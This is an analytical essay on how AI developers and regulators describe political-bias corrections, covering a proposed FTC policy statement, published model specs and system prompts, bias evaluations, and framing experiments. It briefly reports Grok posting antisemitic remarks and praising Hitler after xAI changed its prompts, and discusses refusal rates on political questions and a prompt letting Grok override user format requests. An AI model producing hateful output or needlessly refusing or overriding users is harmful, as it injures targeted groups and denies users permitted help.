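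The objection about authority concerns the FTC's use of a policy statement, which BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls the agency's least binding tool. Sayyed argues that the FTC would have to use the slower rulemaking process that Congress prescribed, with hearings and a record of evidence, to create a general duty for the whole industry. This limits the proposal's direct effect, since the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. But companies remain under pressure because an investigation is expensive even if the company wins, and Arnold & Porter warns that any perceived bias could prompt one.

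### The case for the proposal

Despite these criticisms, Sayyed thinks the FTC has identified a real problem. People use AI systems for important decisions, and they usually cannot see what a developer trained a model to favor. Someone can compare a chatbot's answer with an encyclopedia, but checking one answer will not reveal a pattern across thousands of conversations.

DeepSeek R1 provides an example that doesn't involve American arguments about equity. A company might sell R1 in the United States as an impartial research assistant without disclosing that, as it knows, Chinese rules shaped the model's answers about Taiwan. The FTC could conclude that the company had hidden something its customers would want to know just by comparing what the company promised with what it knew about the product. It would not have to decide who should govern Taiwan. This also partly answers the objection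 that no neutral model exists, because a company can misdescribe a product that was never neutral.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wants the FTC to go further. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the proposal "an important step" and asks the FTC to require a notice when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by an adversarial government. It compares this to existing rules requiring advertisers to disclose hidden connections behind an endorsement. But state media often enters a model accidentally through ordinary training data. To cover that influence, the FTC would have to give up its distinction between deliberate steering and accidental error, and it would then have trouble ignoring accidental racial bias in a hiring tool.

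Sayyed's proposed revisions would keep the part of the theory that works best. The FTC would apply the same rule to every undisclosed aim, whatever its politics, and would limit itself to claims that someone can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or avoided data the company said it would not use. A vendor that advertised "our scores never take race into account" and then added points by race would be liable whichever group received the points, and the FTC would not need to decide whether the points had reduced or increased bias.

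Comments closed on July 31. The attorneys general asked the FTC not to adopt the statement. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. At the end of August, the Federal Register's entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. The FTC does not appear to have adopted or revised it since then.

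## How developers describe their own corrections

Under the FTC's proposal, a company could keep a correction if it clearly told users about it. Several developers already publish documents that partly do this. OpenAI last updated its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and xAI has posted system prompts for its Grok models since May 2025. Meta made a much shorter statement about political bias when it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

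All four companies want their models to treat opposing political views fairly, but they describe that aim differently. Meta says it is removing bias, and Anthropic mostly says it is choosing values. OpenAI and xAI say both, depending on the document and the audience.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule. A user can override a user-level default by asking explicitly, and even hints in the conversation can override a "guideline". Mowshowitz's list of the February 2025 rules, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, includes two user-level defaults on political questions, which are to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

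OpenAI uses politics as an example to explain why it writes defaults. If a model had to work out from general principles how to combine neutrality with helping someone explore ideas freely, its behavior would be hard to predict, so OpenAI picks an answer in advance and lets people change it. This presents neutrality as a design choice, which is closer to an addition framing than to a removal framing.

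The objectivity rule also contains a moral judgment. Under the 2025 versions, the model should describe significant views fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support. On moral questions, it should normally set out the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But if someone asks whether slavery is wrong, it should say yes, because slavery conflicts with widely accepted human rights. Most people will agree with that exception, but OpenAI had to decide which questions it covers.

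OpenAI also tells the model not to pursue an agenda of its own. McKay explains in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* that this rule covers steering users by selective emphasis, and that OpenAI recognized that refusing to discuss a topic can itself serve an agenda. A chatbot that declined every question about immigration would therefore fail OpenAI's standard, even though it never favored a party.

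The Spec tells the model to apply the same standards to everyone and not to discriminate or show favoritism based on protected traits unless they are legally and contextually relevant. This rule is close to anticlassification, but people could dispute what counts as relevant. For example, an employer fixing a faulty hiring test would say that race was relevant to finding the fault.

The October 2026 update reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI presents these as values it has chosen. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The update kept objectivity as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model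 Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. A user who has spent an hour criticizing the Democrats and then asks about tax policy should get the same answer as anyone else.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI dropped the sections "love humanity" and "be curious" and said it was retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is a value, not a style.

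### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec, a set of rules for action, with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In the constitution, Anthropic mostly explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways. It sets a standard of honesty that rules out even white lies and asks Claude to express as much confidence as the evidence supports.

On politics, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of deep disagreements and keeps some professional reserve. Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. It should be able to argue for a position in terms its supporters would accept. Anthropic limits this reserve to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or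 the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if one side won't like the answer.

The comparison to a civil servant justifies balance by Claude's role and involves no claim about what a model would be like without intervention. A civil servant has political opinions like anyone else but keeps them out of the job because the job requires it. A reader who accepts the comparison can agree that Anthropic added this reserve and still think it is appropriate.

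Anthropic also writes that it must decide when to shape Claude's attitudes and when to leave them to the training data. It says that leaving them alone is not automatically truer or safer, and that it is responsible for inaction too. The 21 attorneys general made a similar point when they told the FTC that no model is neutral before someone adjusts it. Developers rarely say this about their own products, because doing so gives up the easiest defense of any correction, which is that the company only took something out.

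Anthropic lists fairness and the protection of vulnerable groups among many considerations that Claude should weigh when a request might cause harm. Concern for vulnerable groups partly resembles antisubordination, though Anthropic does not rank the considerations or specify which groups count. Anthropic was more symmetrical in the system prompt it published for Claude in November 2025. There it told the model to be wary of humor based on stereotypes, including stereotypes of majority groups, an instruction that passes the reversal test from the hiring cases.

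### xAI's prompts for Grok

In its complaint against Colorado, xAI says that Grok should be "maximally truth-seeking" and should answer without regard to political correctness or other prejudices. As evidence it quotes three instructions from the system prompts for Grok 4.1, which it released in November 2025. (It had already released Grok 4.20 by the time it sued.) The prompts give these policies the highest precedence:

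- If a subjective political question forces a format or a partisan response, Grok may ignore the user's restrictions and pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".
- When it searches for material on a controversial question, Grok should look for sources that represent all parties, and should assume that subjective views from the media are biased.
- Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated.

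None of these instructions concerns fairness between groups. The first half of the instruction about sources is an ordinary request for balance. The second half tells the model to assume that the media are biased, which is a judgment about which institutions deserve trust. A developer could have written the same sentence about company press releases or posts on X. The last instruction is also less neutral than it looks. xAI could have told Grok to state any well-substantiated claim, whoever it offends, and that would have included politically incorrect claims. By naming only those, xAI warns the model against one kind of timidity.

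xAI can answer that other developers' models really do err in that direction, so a warning about the opposite error would be useless. That is a reasonable defense, and it resembles Perplexity's reason for looking only at topics censored in China. It depends on evidence that the error exists.

xAI's evidence includes a survey of chatbots on gun control by the Crime Prevention Research Center. On xAI's account, the survey found liberal bias in all the major chatbots, which would include Grok. xAI stresses a single question, whether there are countries where a complete ban on guns or handguns lowered the murder rate. Only Grok and one other system disagreed that there are. Grok supported its answer with studies of Australia, Japan and Venezuela. But three countries cannot show that no such country exists, and xAI describes the three as having banned "certain firearms", which is not a complete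 ban. A well-substantiated claim still needs someone to judge the substantiation.

xAI describes these prompts in the same two ways as its training. It says that Grok gives an "unbiased and objective answer", and it also calls the three instructions "editorial judgments".

### Meta's statement on Llama 4

Of the four, Meta's statement of April 2025 most clearly frames the correction as a removal. Meta wrote that leading language models have historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, blamed the training data available on the internet, and said its goal was to remove the bias. It wanted Llama to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue.

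Blaming the internet matters to this framing because it implies that no developer chose the lean. That explanation is doubtful. Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found that chatbots mostly gave left-of-center answers to political questionnaires, while models that had not been post-trained scored near the center. Those models often answer incoherently, so their scores are weak evidence. But if the pattern is real, at least some of the lean came from developers' post-training, and Meta would be undoing choices made by companies like itself.

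A model that has only learned to continue internet text does not balance two sides of an issue unless someone trains it to, but Meta also presents "both sides" as the state a model returns to once the lean is gone.

### The instructions side by side

The companies' instructions differ less than their wording suggests. The table compares the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and November 2025 system prompt, and the Grok 4.1 instructions that xAI quotes.

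| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks a contested value question, such as whether abortion is wrong | Describe the main views and take no side by default | Give balanced information; Claude may decline to share an opinion | Pursue a non-partisan viewpoint |
| A user asks for a one-sided essay | Write it, since an explicit request overrides the default | Write the case that supporters would make, then note opposing views | Grok may set aside a partisan format if the question is subjective |
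| The evidence strongly favors one side | Give each view attention in proportion to its support | State the conclusion plainly | State it even if it is politically incorrect |

The developers differ most on who decides when balance applies. OpenAI leaves that decision to the user. Grok may overrule a user who wants a partisan answer under xAI's instruction. Anthropic falls in between, because Claude writes the requested essay but adds the other side at the end. A business that builds a debate-practice tool on Claude can turn this off.

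Anthropic and xAI, the two companies that describe themselves most differently, agree on how their models may handle demands for a one-word answer. If a user writes, "Was the Iraq War justified? Yes or no only," Anthropic's November 2025 prompt allows Claude to decline the format because the issue is contested and explain why a longer answer is better. Grok's prompt allows nearly the same thing. xAI calls this truth-seeking, while Anthropic calls it even-handedness.

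The instructions leave room for different answers. All three companies require the model to separate open questions from settled ones, but they could draw the line in different places. Economists disagree about whether a minimum wage increase reduces employment, and a model could treat this factual question as open or as settled in either direction without breaking any of these rules. The documents also give little help with loaded questions, where a neutral tone is of little use if the model has accepted a false premise. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised its guidance on loaded questions in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

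### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured political bias

OpenAI published *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, running from a charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. Another OpenAI model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
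- amplifying the user's political anger
- expressing a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another without good reason
- refusing to engage for political reasons

OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than earlier ones. They stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted prompts but did worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If one response in a hundred were political (an invented figure), the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of those responses. The test used prompts in American English and did not cover answers based on web searches.

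Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) used prompt pairs, the method Vought suggested to federal agencies a month later. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough, engaged and well argued. It also recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model being tested refused.

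Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model to grade it, so it is some reassurance that two competitors scored higher than its models. When Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgments, whereas human raters agreed with each other on 85%. Agreement between models is a weaker check than it seems, because they learned from much of the same text and could make the same mistakes. The test covered only American politics and single exchanges, so it could not detect a model that drifts toward the user's views over a long conversation.

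Meta reported less and did not publish its test questions. It said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of debated political and social questions, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and that fewer than 1% of refusals were unequal between sides. It also said that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok did, and half as often as Llama 3.3. On Anthropic's prompts, Llama 4 refused 9% of the time, more than any other model tested. Both refusal rates can be right, because Anthropic's prompts included requests for essays and jokes as well as questions.

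### Where each measure puts zero

Every measure of bias has to define what counts as unbiased. OpenAI uses its own standard of objectivity, and a model scores zero if the grader finds none of the five behaviors. The test can therefore show whether a model follows OpenAI's standard, but not whether that standard is neutral. Anthropic counts a model as unbiased if it treats two opposite requests alike. Meta used equal refusals as the baseline for one of its figures. For another, it used a competitor's product, Grok, and readers can't interpret that comparison unless they already know how far Grok leans.

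Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a different baseline for neutrality, "maximum equal approval". An answer on a controversial topic is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray argues that neutrality can't mean having no effect on anyone's beliefs, because a model would have to lie to stop people from changing their minds. Stray also argues that accuracy is not enough, because someone can mislead using only true facts, and considers "objectivity" too incoherent to use.

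Suppose a model is asked about laws that require voters to show identification. It writes equally strong essays for and against them, and begins each by telling the user that it agrees with them. The model would do perfectly on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness and on Meta's count of refusals, but OpenAI's grader would mark down every answer for expressing a political opinion as the model's own.

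The other model always gives a calm summary of both sides and no opinion, so OpenAI's grader flags nothing. But when 100 supporters and 100 opponents of these laws read the summary, 80 supporters and 50 opponents say it represents them fairly, so it is biased by Stray's standard. If the developer rewrites it so that 65 people on each side approve, the total is still 130, but the summary is now neutral by that standard.

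An advantage of Stray's definition is that it doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of its own fairness. But it is hard to apply strictly, because an answer approved by 80% of one side and 78% of the other would fail the equality condition, while one approved by only 60% of each would pass. A usable version therefore needs some tolerance, and someone has to decide what the sides are. If one side believes something false, fewer people on that side may approve of an accurate answer, so a developer who wanted equal approval would be under pressure to soften it.

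Like other prompt-pair tests, Anthropic's test rewards equal treatment even when the evidence favors one side. OpenAI's test avoids this problem in principle because it penalizes unequal coverage only when there is no good reason for it, but the grader must be able to identify a good reason.

When a company reports that it "reduced bias", it means that the model moved closer to what the company defines as unbiased. That can be an improvement, and a reader who shares the company's standard should welcome it. But calling the change a removal of bias depends on the choice of standard, and the reported reduction doesn't show that the standard is the right one.

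### xAI's account of a competitor's revision

After describing Grok in the complaint, xAI alleges that its competitors' models favor whatever their developers consider politically correct. Its example is Anthropic, which changed Claude's system prompts in November 2025 "after receiving pushback that its model was too politically liberal". xAI writes that the new model "purports to be more politically evenhanded".

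xAI's example does not fit its accusation of political correctness, because by xAI's own account Anthropic moved Claude away from a liberal lean. xAI may only have meant that developers make political choices and revise them, which would support its argument about speech. The same is true of Grok, yet xAI describes Grok's instructions as serving the truth and Claude's as responding to complaints.

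Both sets of instructions ask for balance. xAI tells Grok to find sources representing all parties and to aim for a non-partisan view, which is what most people mean by even-handedness. Anthropic had asked Claude for balance before November 2025. The system prompt it made public in March 2024 told Claude to help people express widely held views it disagreed with and then discuss broader perspectives.

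In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Elon Musk called this false, complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. In early July, xAI added two instructions to the prompt for Grok's account on X, one to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and one about politically incorrect claims. Both are among the three instructions that xAI later quoted to the court.

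Two days later the account posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness and apologized. It blamed other instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. If that explanation is right, the deleted line was not the main cause, and xAI had some reason to use it again in Grok 4.1. Even so, xAI revised its prompts after hearing that its model leaned left, as xAI says Anthropic did.

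What prompted the revisions doesn't make either one wrong. A complaint about bias can be correct, and a company that ignored every such complaint would judge its product poorly. Whether Claude or Grok became fairer depends on how their answers changed, and the two scored almost the same on Anthropic's test.

### What developers gain and risk by stating their values

The simplest reason to publish values is honesty. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that users of its own products should be able to see the important rules behind a model's behavior and the reasons for them. It also promised to disclose more when it significantly adapts that behavior, for example to comply with local law. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a pledge not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, so someone who later found such a message could hold the company to its word.

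OpenAI also listed a less flattering aim in 2025, to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. Users are better off knowing this, since the company would be cautious whether or not it admitted it, though a critic could quote the admission as proof that OpenAI's neutrality is really commercial caution.

Outsiders can examine a correction when the developer publishes the text behind it. Mowshowitz could compare two versions of the Model Spec line by line and see which values had been removed. Reporters could read Grok's new instructions within days of the July 2025 change. But nobody outside Perplexity can read the answers used to train R1 1776.

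Informing ordinary users is a weaker benefit of publishing the Model Spec, because few people will read such a long document before asking a chatbot about tariffs. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about instructions from the company whose product they are using, and that those companies may not know about OpenAI's own system messages. The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so reading it would not tell someone how ChatGPT would actually answer. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

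The main drawback of stating a value is that critics can quote it. xAI cited Anthropic's post about even-handedness as evidence that Anthropic makes political adjustments. Under the federal purchasing order, an agency could cite a vendor's constitution as evidence that the vendor intentionally encoded a judgment, and the vendor could cite the same text as disclosure. A company that said only "we removed bias" would reveal less about what it had done and give critics less to quote.

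That gives developers a reason to prefer the removal framing even when it is less accurate. Kim described a similar incentive for employers, who may avoid looking for bias if they have to legally defend every correction. Developers who write down their reasons for a change invite disputes about those reasons, and they might never have to explain the change if they made it quietly.

Describing a correction as removing bias is also risky, however, because others can test the claim. Meta said its goal was to remove bias, and seven months later Anthropic reported that Llama 4 was much less even-handed than five other models. Meta would have been harder to embarrass if it had said that it wanted Llama to answer more political questions and had trained it to do so, a claim its own refusal figures support.

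A developer can also separate the finding from the value judgment. OpenAI could report that GPT-5 expresses political opinions less often than its earlier models did, and say separately that it thinks a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users should not express them. A critic who thinks chatbots should disclose their political leanings could then accept the finding and dispute the value judgment.

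## Experiments on whether the wording changes people's judgment

Developers, officials and litigants choose their words as though people will accept a removal more readily than an addition. A researcher could test that by describing the same correction in two ways. With the invented hiring test, for example, every participant would read that the employer added 5 points to Group B's scores and hired 30 more people. Half would also read that the employer had "removed a bias from the test", and the other half that it had "added a fairness adjustment".

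A limited search, mainly of work from 2025 and 2026, found no experiment like this on an algorithm or AI model. The nearest experiments changed something besides the label, such as the reason for a correction or who would lose by it.

### When a framing effect is a mistake

Suppose 60% of participants who read about removing a bias approve of the 5 points, but only 45% of those who read about adding an adjustment do. If the researcher has also shown everyone the performance records, so that they all know the test underrated Group B by 5 points, the gap reflects a mistake, because some people's approval depended on wording that has no bearing on what the employer did.

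For participants who have seen no records, the wording is evidence about the test. People usually talk about removing a bias from a test when the test underrated somebody, so a participant who reads that phrase can reasonably conclude that the 30 extra hires will do the job as well as others who passed, and approve for that reason. If the test was accurate, the participant still reasoned well, and the employer who misdescribed the test is to blame.

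The same applies to wording that reveals a correction's purpose or who loses out from it. Someone may support repairing a faulty test but oppose a remedy for past discrimination that denies a Group A applicant a job. An experimenter who describes the repair to some people and the remedy to others is asking about two different corrections, so different answers don't show that people are confused.

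### Algorithms that favor a group

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports a study fairly close to the missing experiment. The researchers asked 598 US residents about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews, and another 595 about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Some participants read that, among similar people, the algorithm favored groups that had historically faced discrimination. Others read that it favored historically privileged groups, or that it treated everyone equally, and a control group read nothing about this. The researchers left the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory" out of the descriptions because those words might sway people.

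Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that certain groups had long faced discrimination in hiring or bail decisions, and still did. A removal framing relies on this baseline, since favoring the victims of an unjust system can count as undoing the injustice. But the paragraphs had no significant effect on how fair, trustworthy or objective people thought any of the algorithms were, or on support for them.

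The experiments were large enough to detect a small-to-medium effect but could have missed a smaller one. In the hiring experiment, the team also recruited the participants who would read the paragraphs a week later than the others, so that comparison was not fully randomized. The bail experiment did not have this flaw and gave the same result. A more likely explanation is that most participants already knew the history. When the team later asked participants to name marginalized groups, 81.6% mentioned racial minorities.

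Participants cared much more about whom the algorithm favored. In the hiring experiment, they rated equal treatment highest, favoring marginalized groups lower, and favoring privileged groups lowest. In the bail experiment, they rated both kinds of favoritism about equally badly. Liberals rated the hiring algorithm that favored marginalized groups as highly as the one that treated everyone equally, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favored privileged groups. This split among ordinary Americans roughly matches the division between antisubordination and anticlassification. In the bail experiment, the clearer split was by race, with non-White participants rating the algorithm that favored marginalized groups higher than White participants did.

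Lima and colleagues suggest that designers could introduce such algorithms by emphasizing their justice rather than their preference for a group, but they did not test this. Their result gives some reason to doubt that it would work, although reading about an unjust system is different from reading that an algorithm repairs it.

In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers changed people's minds with a short passage. In July 2020 they surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 Americans about tools that estimate how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial. Without background information, 90% of participants preferred a tool that ignored race to one that used it, and 65% preferred one that ignored gender.

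Other participants first read a summary of an expert argument against race-blind tools. Experts argue that police often arrest Black men for minor offenses but let white men go, so three prior arrests are weaker evidence of risk for a Black defendant than for a white one. A tool that ignores race therefore overestimates the risk from Black defendants, according to this argument. On average, people who read the summary had no statistically significant preference for the race-blind tool. The summary had a similar effect on 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers. The lawyers' result is a little surprising, given how strongly their profession has argued for race-blindness.

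The summary did relabel the race-blind tool by calling it discriminatory at the end. But participants also learned that the tool had a fault that harmed Black defendants. Anyone who had opposed using race because they expected it to hurt Black people had a good reason to reconsider, so the change of mind looks like ordinary persuasion.

Another group of participants saw release figures without any explanation. The race-blind tool always released 50 out of 100 defendants from each group, while the race-specific tool might release, say, 70 Black and 30 white defendants. Support for the race-specific tool rose with the number of Black defendants it released, but stayed below its level after the expert argument. Nyarko and colleagues don't know why, but guess that the examples in the argument were easier to relate to. The reason may instead be that participants learned of an error from the argument,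 whereas the figures showed only that one group gained and the other lost. Many who chose the race-specific tool after reading the argument said it would predict better. If so, participants were making a distinction like the one between the faulty hiring test and the accurate one, and were more willing to use race to fix a fault than to change how many people were released from each group.

Nyarko and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 100 online workers, in which 21% thought it fair for such a tool to use race. The figure was 42% when respondents were asked to assume that race made the predictions more accurate. For gender, it rose from 26% to 55%. Here too, the second question included a new fact.

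Some people care about more than accuracy, however. *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) reports that women objected more strongly than men to a course-recommendation algorithm that used gender if this meant recommending science to fewer women, even when using gender made the algorithm more accurate. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that people asked about dividing loan money tended to prefer shares that reflected each applicant's likelihood of repaying, but also showed some support for affirmative action.

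### Two objections to affirmative action

Survey researchers tested descriptions of affirmative action long before they asked the public about algorithms. *Revitalizing the Measurement of White Americans' Racial Attitudes* (Kinder and Sanders, 1986) describes a wording experiment in a 1985 pilot survey for the American National Election Studies. All respondents heard that some people favor giving Black workers preference in hiring and promotion because of past discrimination. Half then heard the objection that this "discriminates against whites", and the other half heard that it "gives blacks advantages they haven't earned". A question about reserving college places for Black students had the same two versions.

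The choice of objection barely affected how many white respondents were strongly opposed. On hiring, the share was 67.3% among those who heard about discrimination against whites and 62.5% among those who heard about unearned advantages. On college places, the shares were 53.9% and 52.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the survey had only about 150 white respondents per version, so it could easily have missed a true difference of ten points.

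The wording did change which other attitudes were correlated with people's opinions. Under the "unearned advantages" version, people who said that preferential treatment disgusted them were more likely to oppose it in hiring, with a correlation of .34 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with .09 under the other version. Opposition was also more closely correlated with approval of President Reagan, at .33 compared with .07. *Mimicking Political Debate with Survey Questions* (Kinder and Sanders, 1990, in *Social Cognition*), which apparently uses the same survey, also reports that opinions given under the "unfair advantage" wording drew more on prejudice and less on political principles or on fears for one's own family and group.

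So a description can change the grounds on which people argue while leaving the level of support about the same. A politician may care about those grounds as much as about the totals. But the experiment did not compare a removal framing with an addition framing, because both versions included the removal argument, that preferences make up for past discrimination, and both objections treated preferences as an addition. The objections also differed in substance. One identifies who loses, and the other concerns what the beneficiaries deserve, so a person can sensibly give them different weight.

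Kinder and Nelson (1990), in *Empirical Investigations of Opinion Frames and Survey Responses*, compared questions with and without the rival arguments. Including the arguments made it easier for people to state an opinion, but the opinions were generally no more extreme or stable. A slogan about "removing bias" might likewise help people state an opinion about an unfamiliar algorithm without changing the minds of those who already had one.

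### Six versions of affirmative action

A much larger effect appears in Haley and Sidanius (2006), in *The Positive and Negative Framing of Affirmative Action*. They used a 1996 telephone survey of Los Angeles County and analyzed the answers of 328 US citizens, of whom 151 were White, 129 Black and 48 Latino. Each person said how strongly they supported or opposed six versions of affirmative action, which the interviewer read in random order. From most to least popular, they were:

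- Training for certain groups "so they can compete equally"
- Outreach, meaning "a special effort to find qualified people from certain groups"
- "Using membership in certain groups as a tie-breaker when applicants are equally qualified"
- "Using group membership as one of several considerations"
- "Quotas, that is, setting aside places for certain groups"
- "Giving preference to members of certain groups who are less qualified than someone else"

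The version of affirmative action had an effect size of .58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .33 for the respondent's race or ethnicity. All three groups ranked the versions in nearly the same order. White respondents were more opposed to every version, and the gap between them and the other respondents was about as wide for training as for preferring less qualified applicants. Promoting affirmative action as training would therefore win support from all three groups but would not narrow the gap between them.

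The six versions that Haley and Sidanius call "frames" would have employers do different things. Training Group B before the hiring test involves no adjustment of scores, so the Group A applicant with 67 loses only to people who score higher. If the test is accurate, the 5 points amount to preferring a less qualified applicant. A person who supports the training and opposes the preference is responding to a difference in who gets the job. The effect is large, but it provides almost no evidence about whether people would judge one policy differently under two names.

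The interviewers also asked respondents what they thought of when they heard only the name "affirmative action". Black and Latino respondents leaned toward training and outreach, while White respondents leaned slightly toward quotas and preferences. People who scored high on a measure of support for hierarchy among social groups were more likely to think of affirmative action in terms they disliked. These are correlations, so people's opinions of affirmative action may have shaped how they described it as much as the reverse. Similarly, someone who calls a correction "adding ideology" may have disliked it before choosing that phrase.

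An older experiment, which Haley and Sidanius summarize, is closer to a test of the removal framing. White college students were more supportive of an affirmative action policy when the researchers presented it with a social justification. By contrast, two paragraphs on past discrimination had no detectable effect in the hiring and bail experiments. A justification is information about a policy's purpose, and it is not a mistake to support a policy because of its purpose.

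### Drugs that enable or enhance

Drugs are easier to hold constant while the wording changes, because a company can advertise the same pill in two ways. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional or cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to change traits they thought fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration.

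The researchers then varied the advertising taglines. People became more interested in changing a fundamental trait, and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones, when the tagline presented the drug as enabling their fundamental self instead of enhancing it. The researchers concluded that advertisers can "successfully disarm the identity concerns" that would otherwise put healthy people off, according to a passage quoted by the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization.

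"Enabling" works much like a removal framing. It presents the true self as the baseline and shyness as something in the way, whereas "enhancing" suggests that the drug adds something the person never had. Of these experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that moving the baseline changes how people respond. But participants might take "enabling" to mean a milder drug that leaves the personality alone, and it would be reasonable to want that drug more. The experiment would show a mistake only if participants knew exactly what the pill did and still based their choice on the tagline.

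The result may also not carry over to hiring models or chatbots. The person who takes a pill gets the benefit and bears the risk, whereas an applicant with a score of 67 can lose a job when a hiring model is corrected. Riis and colleagues also found that people's moral view of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. A tagline that makes people want a product may therefore do little to persuade them that the law should allow it, and most disputes over corrections are about permission.

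### What people want from AI services

In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important various features were when they chose an AI service. Answers ran from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important), and these were the averages:

| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
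| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal or dangerous content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing biases to ensure fairness | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive societal values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans rated reducing biases almost a full point above encouraging positive values, and Germans rated it about a third of a point above. Respondents were rating different aims, so the gap may not reflect a preference for removals over additions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think of bias reduction mainly as correcting skewed data, and of promoting values as possibly changing outputs "even when those outputs align with real-world data". A respondent could want skewed data corrected but not want accurate outputs made more positive.

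Respondents could also decide for themselves what counted as bias. Someone who wants more women in pictures of doctors and someone who wants chatbots to stop leaning left could both answer 7. A developer can therefore learn little from high support for "reducing bias" about how people would receive any particular correction. The Americans answered within two weeks of Google's decision to pause Gemini's pictures of people, which may have affected what some of them had in mind.

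### Slant that people notice without a label

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) changed a model's answers and left out the description. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments by comparing pairs of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that the answers were anonymous, so a company's reputation could not affect the ratings. The developers' own tests of political bias had used other models as graders rather than people.

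Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, they saw a left lean in almost every model's answer. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. These ratings are perceptions, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favor one party. But agreement across parties makes the ratings harder to dismiss as Republican grievance.

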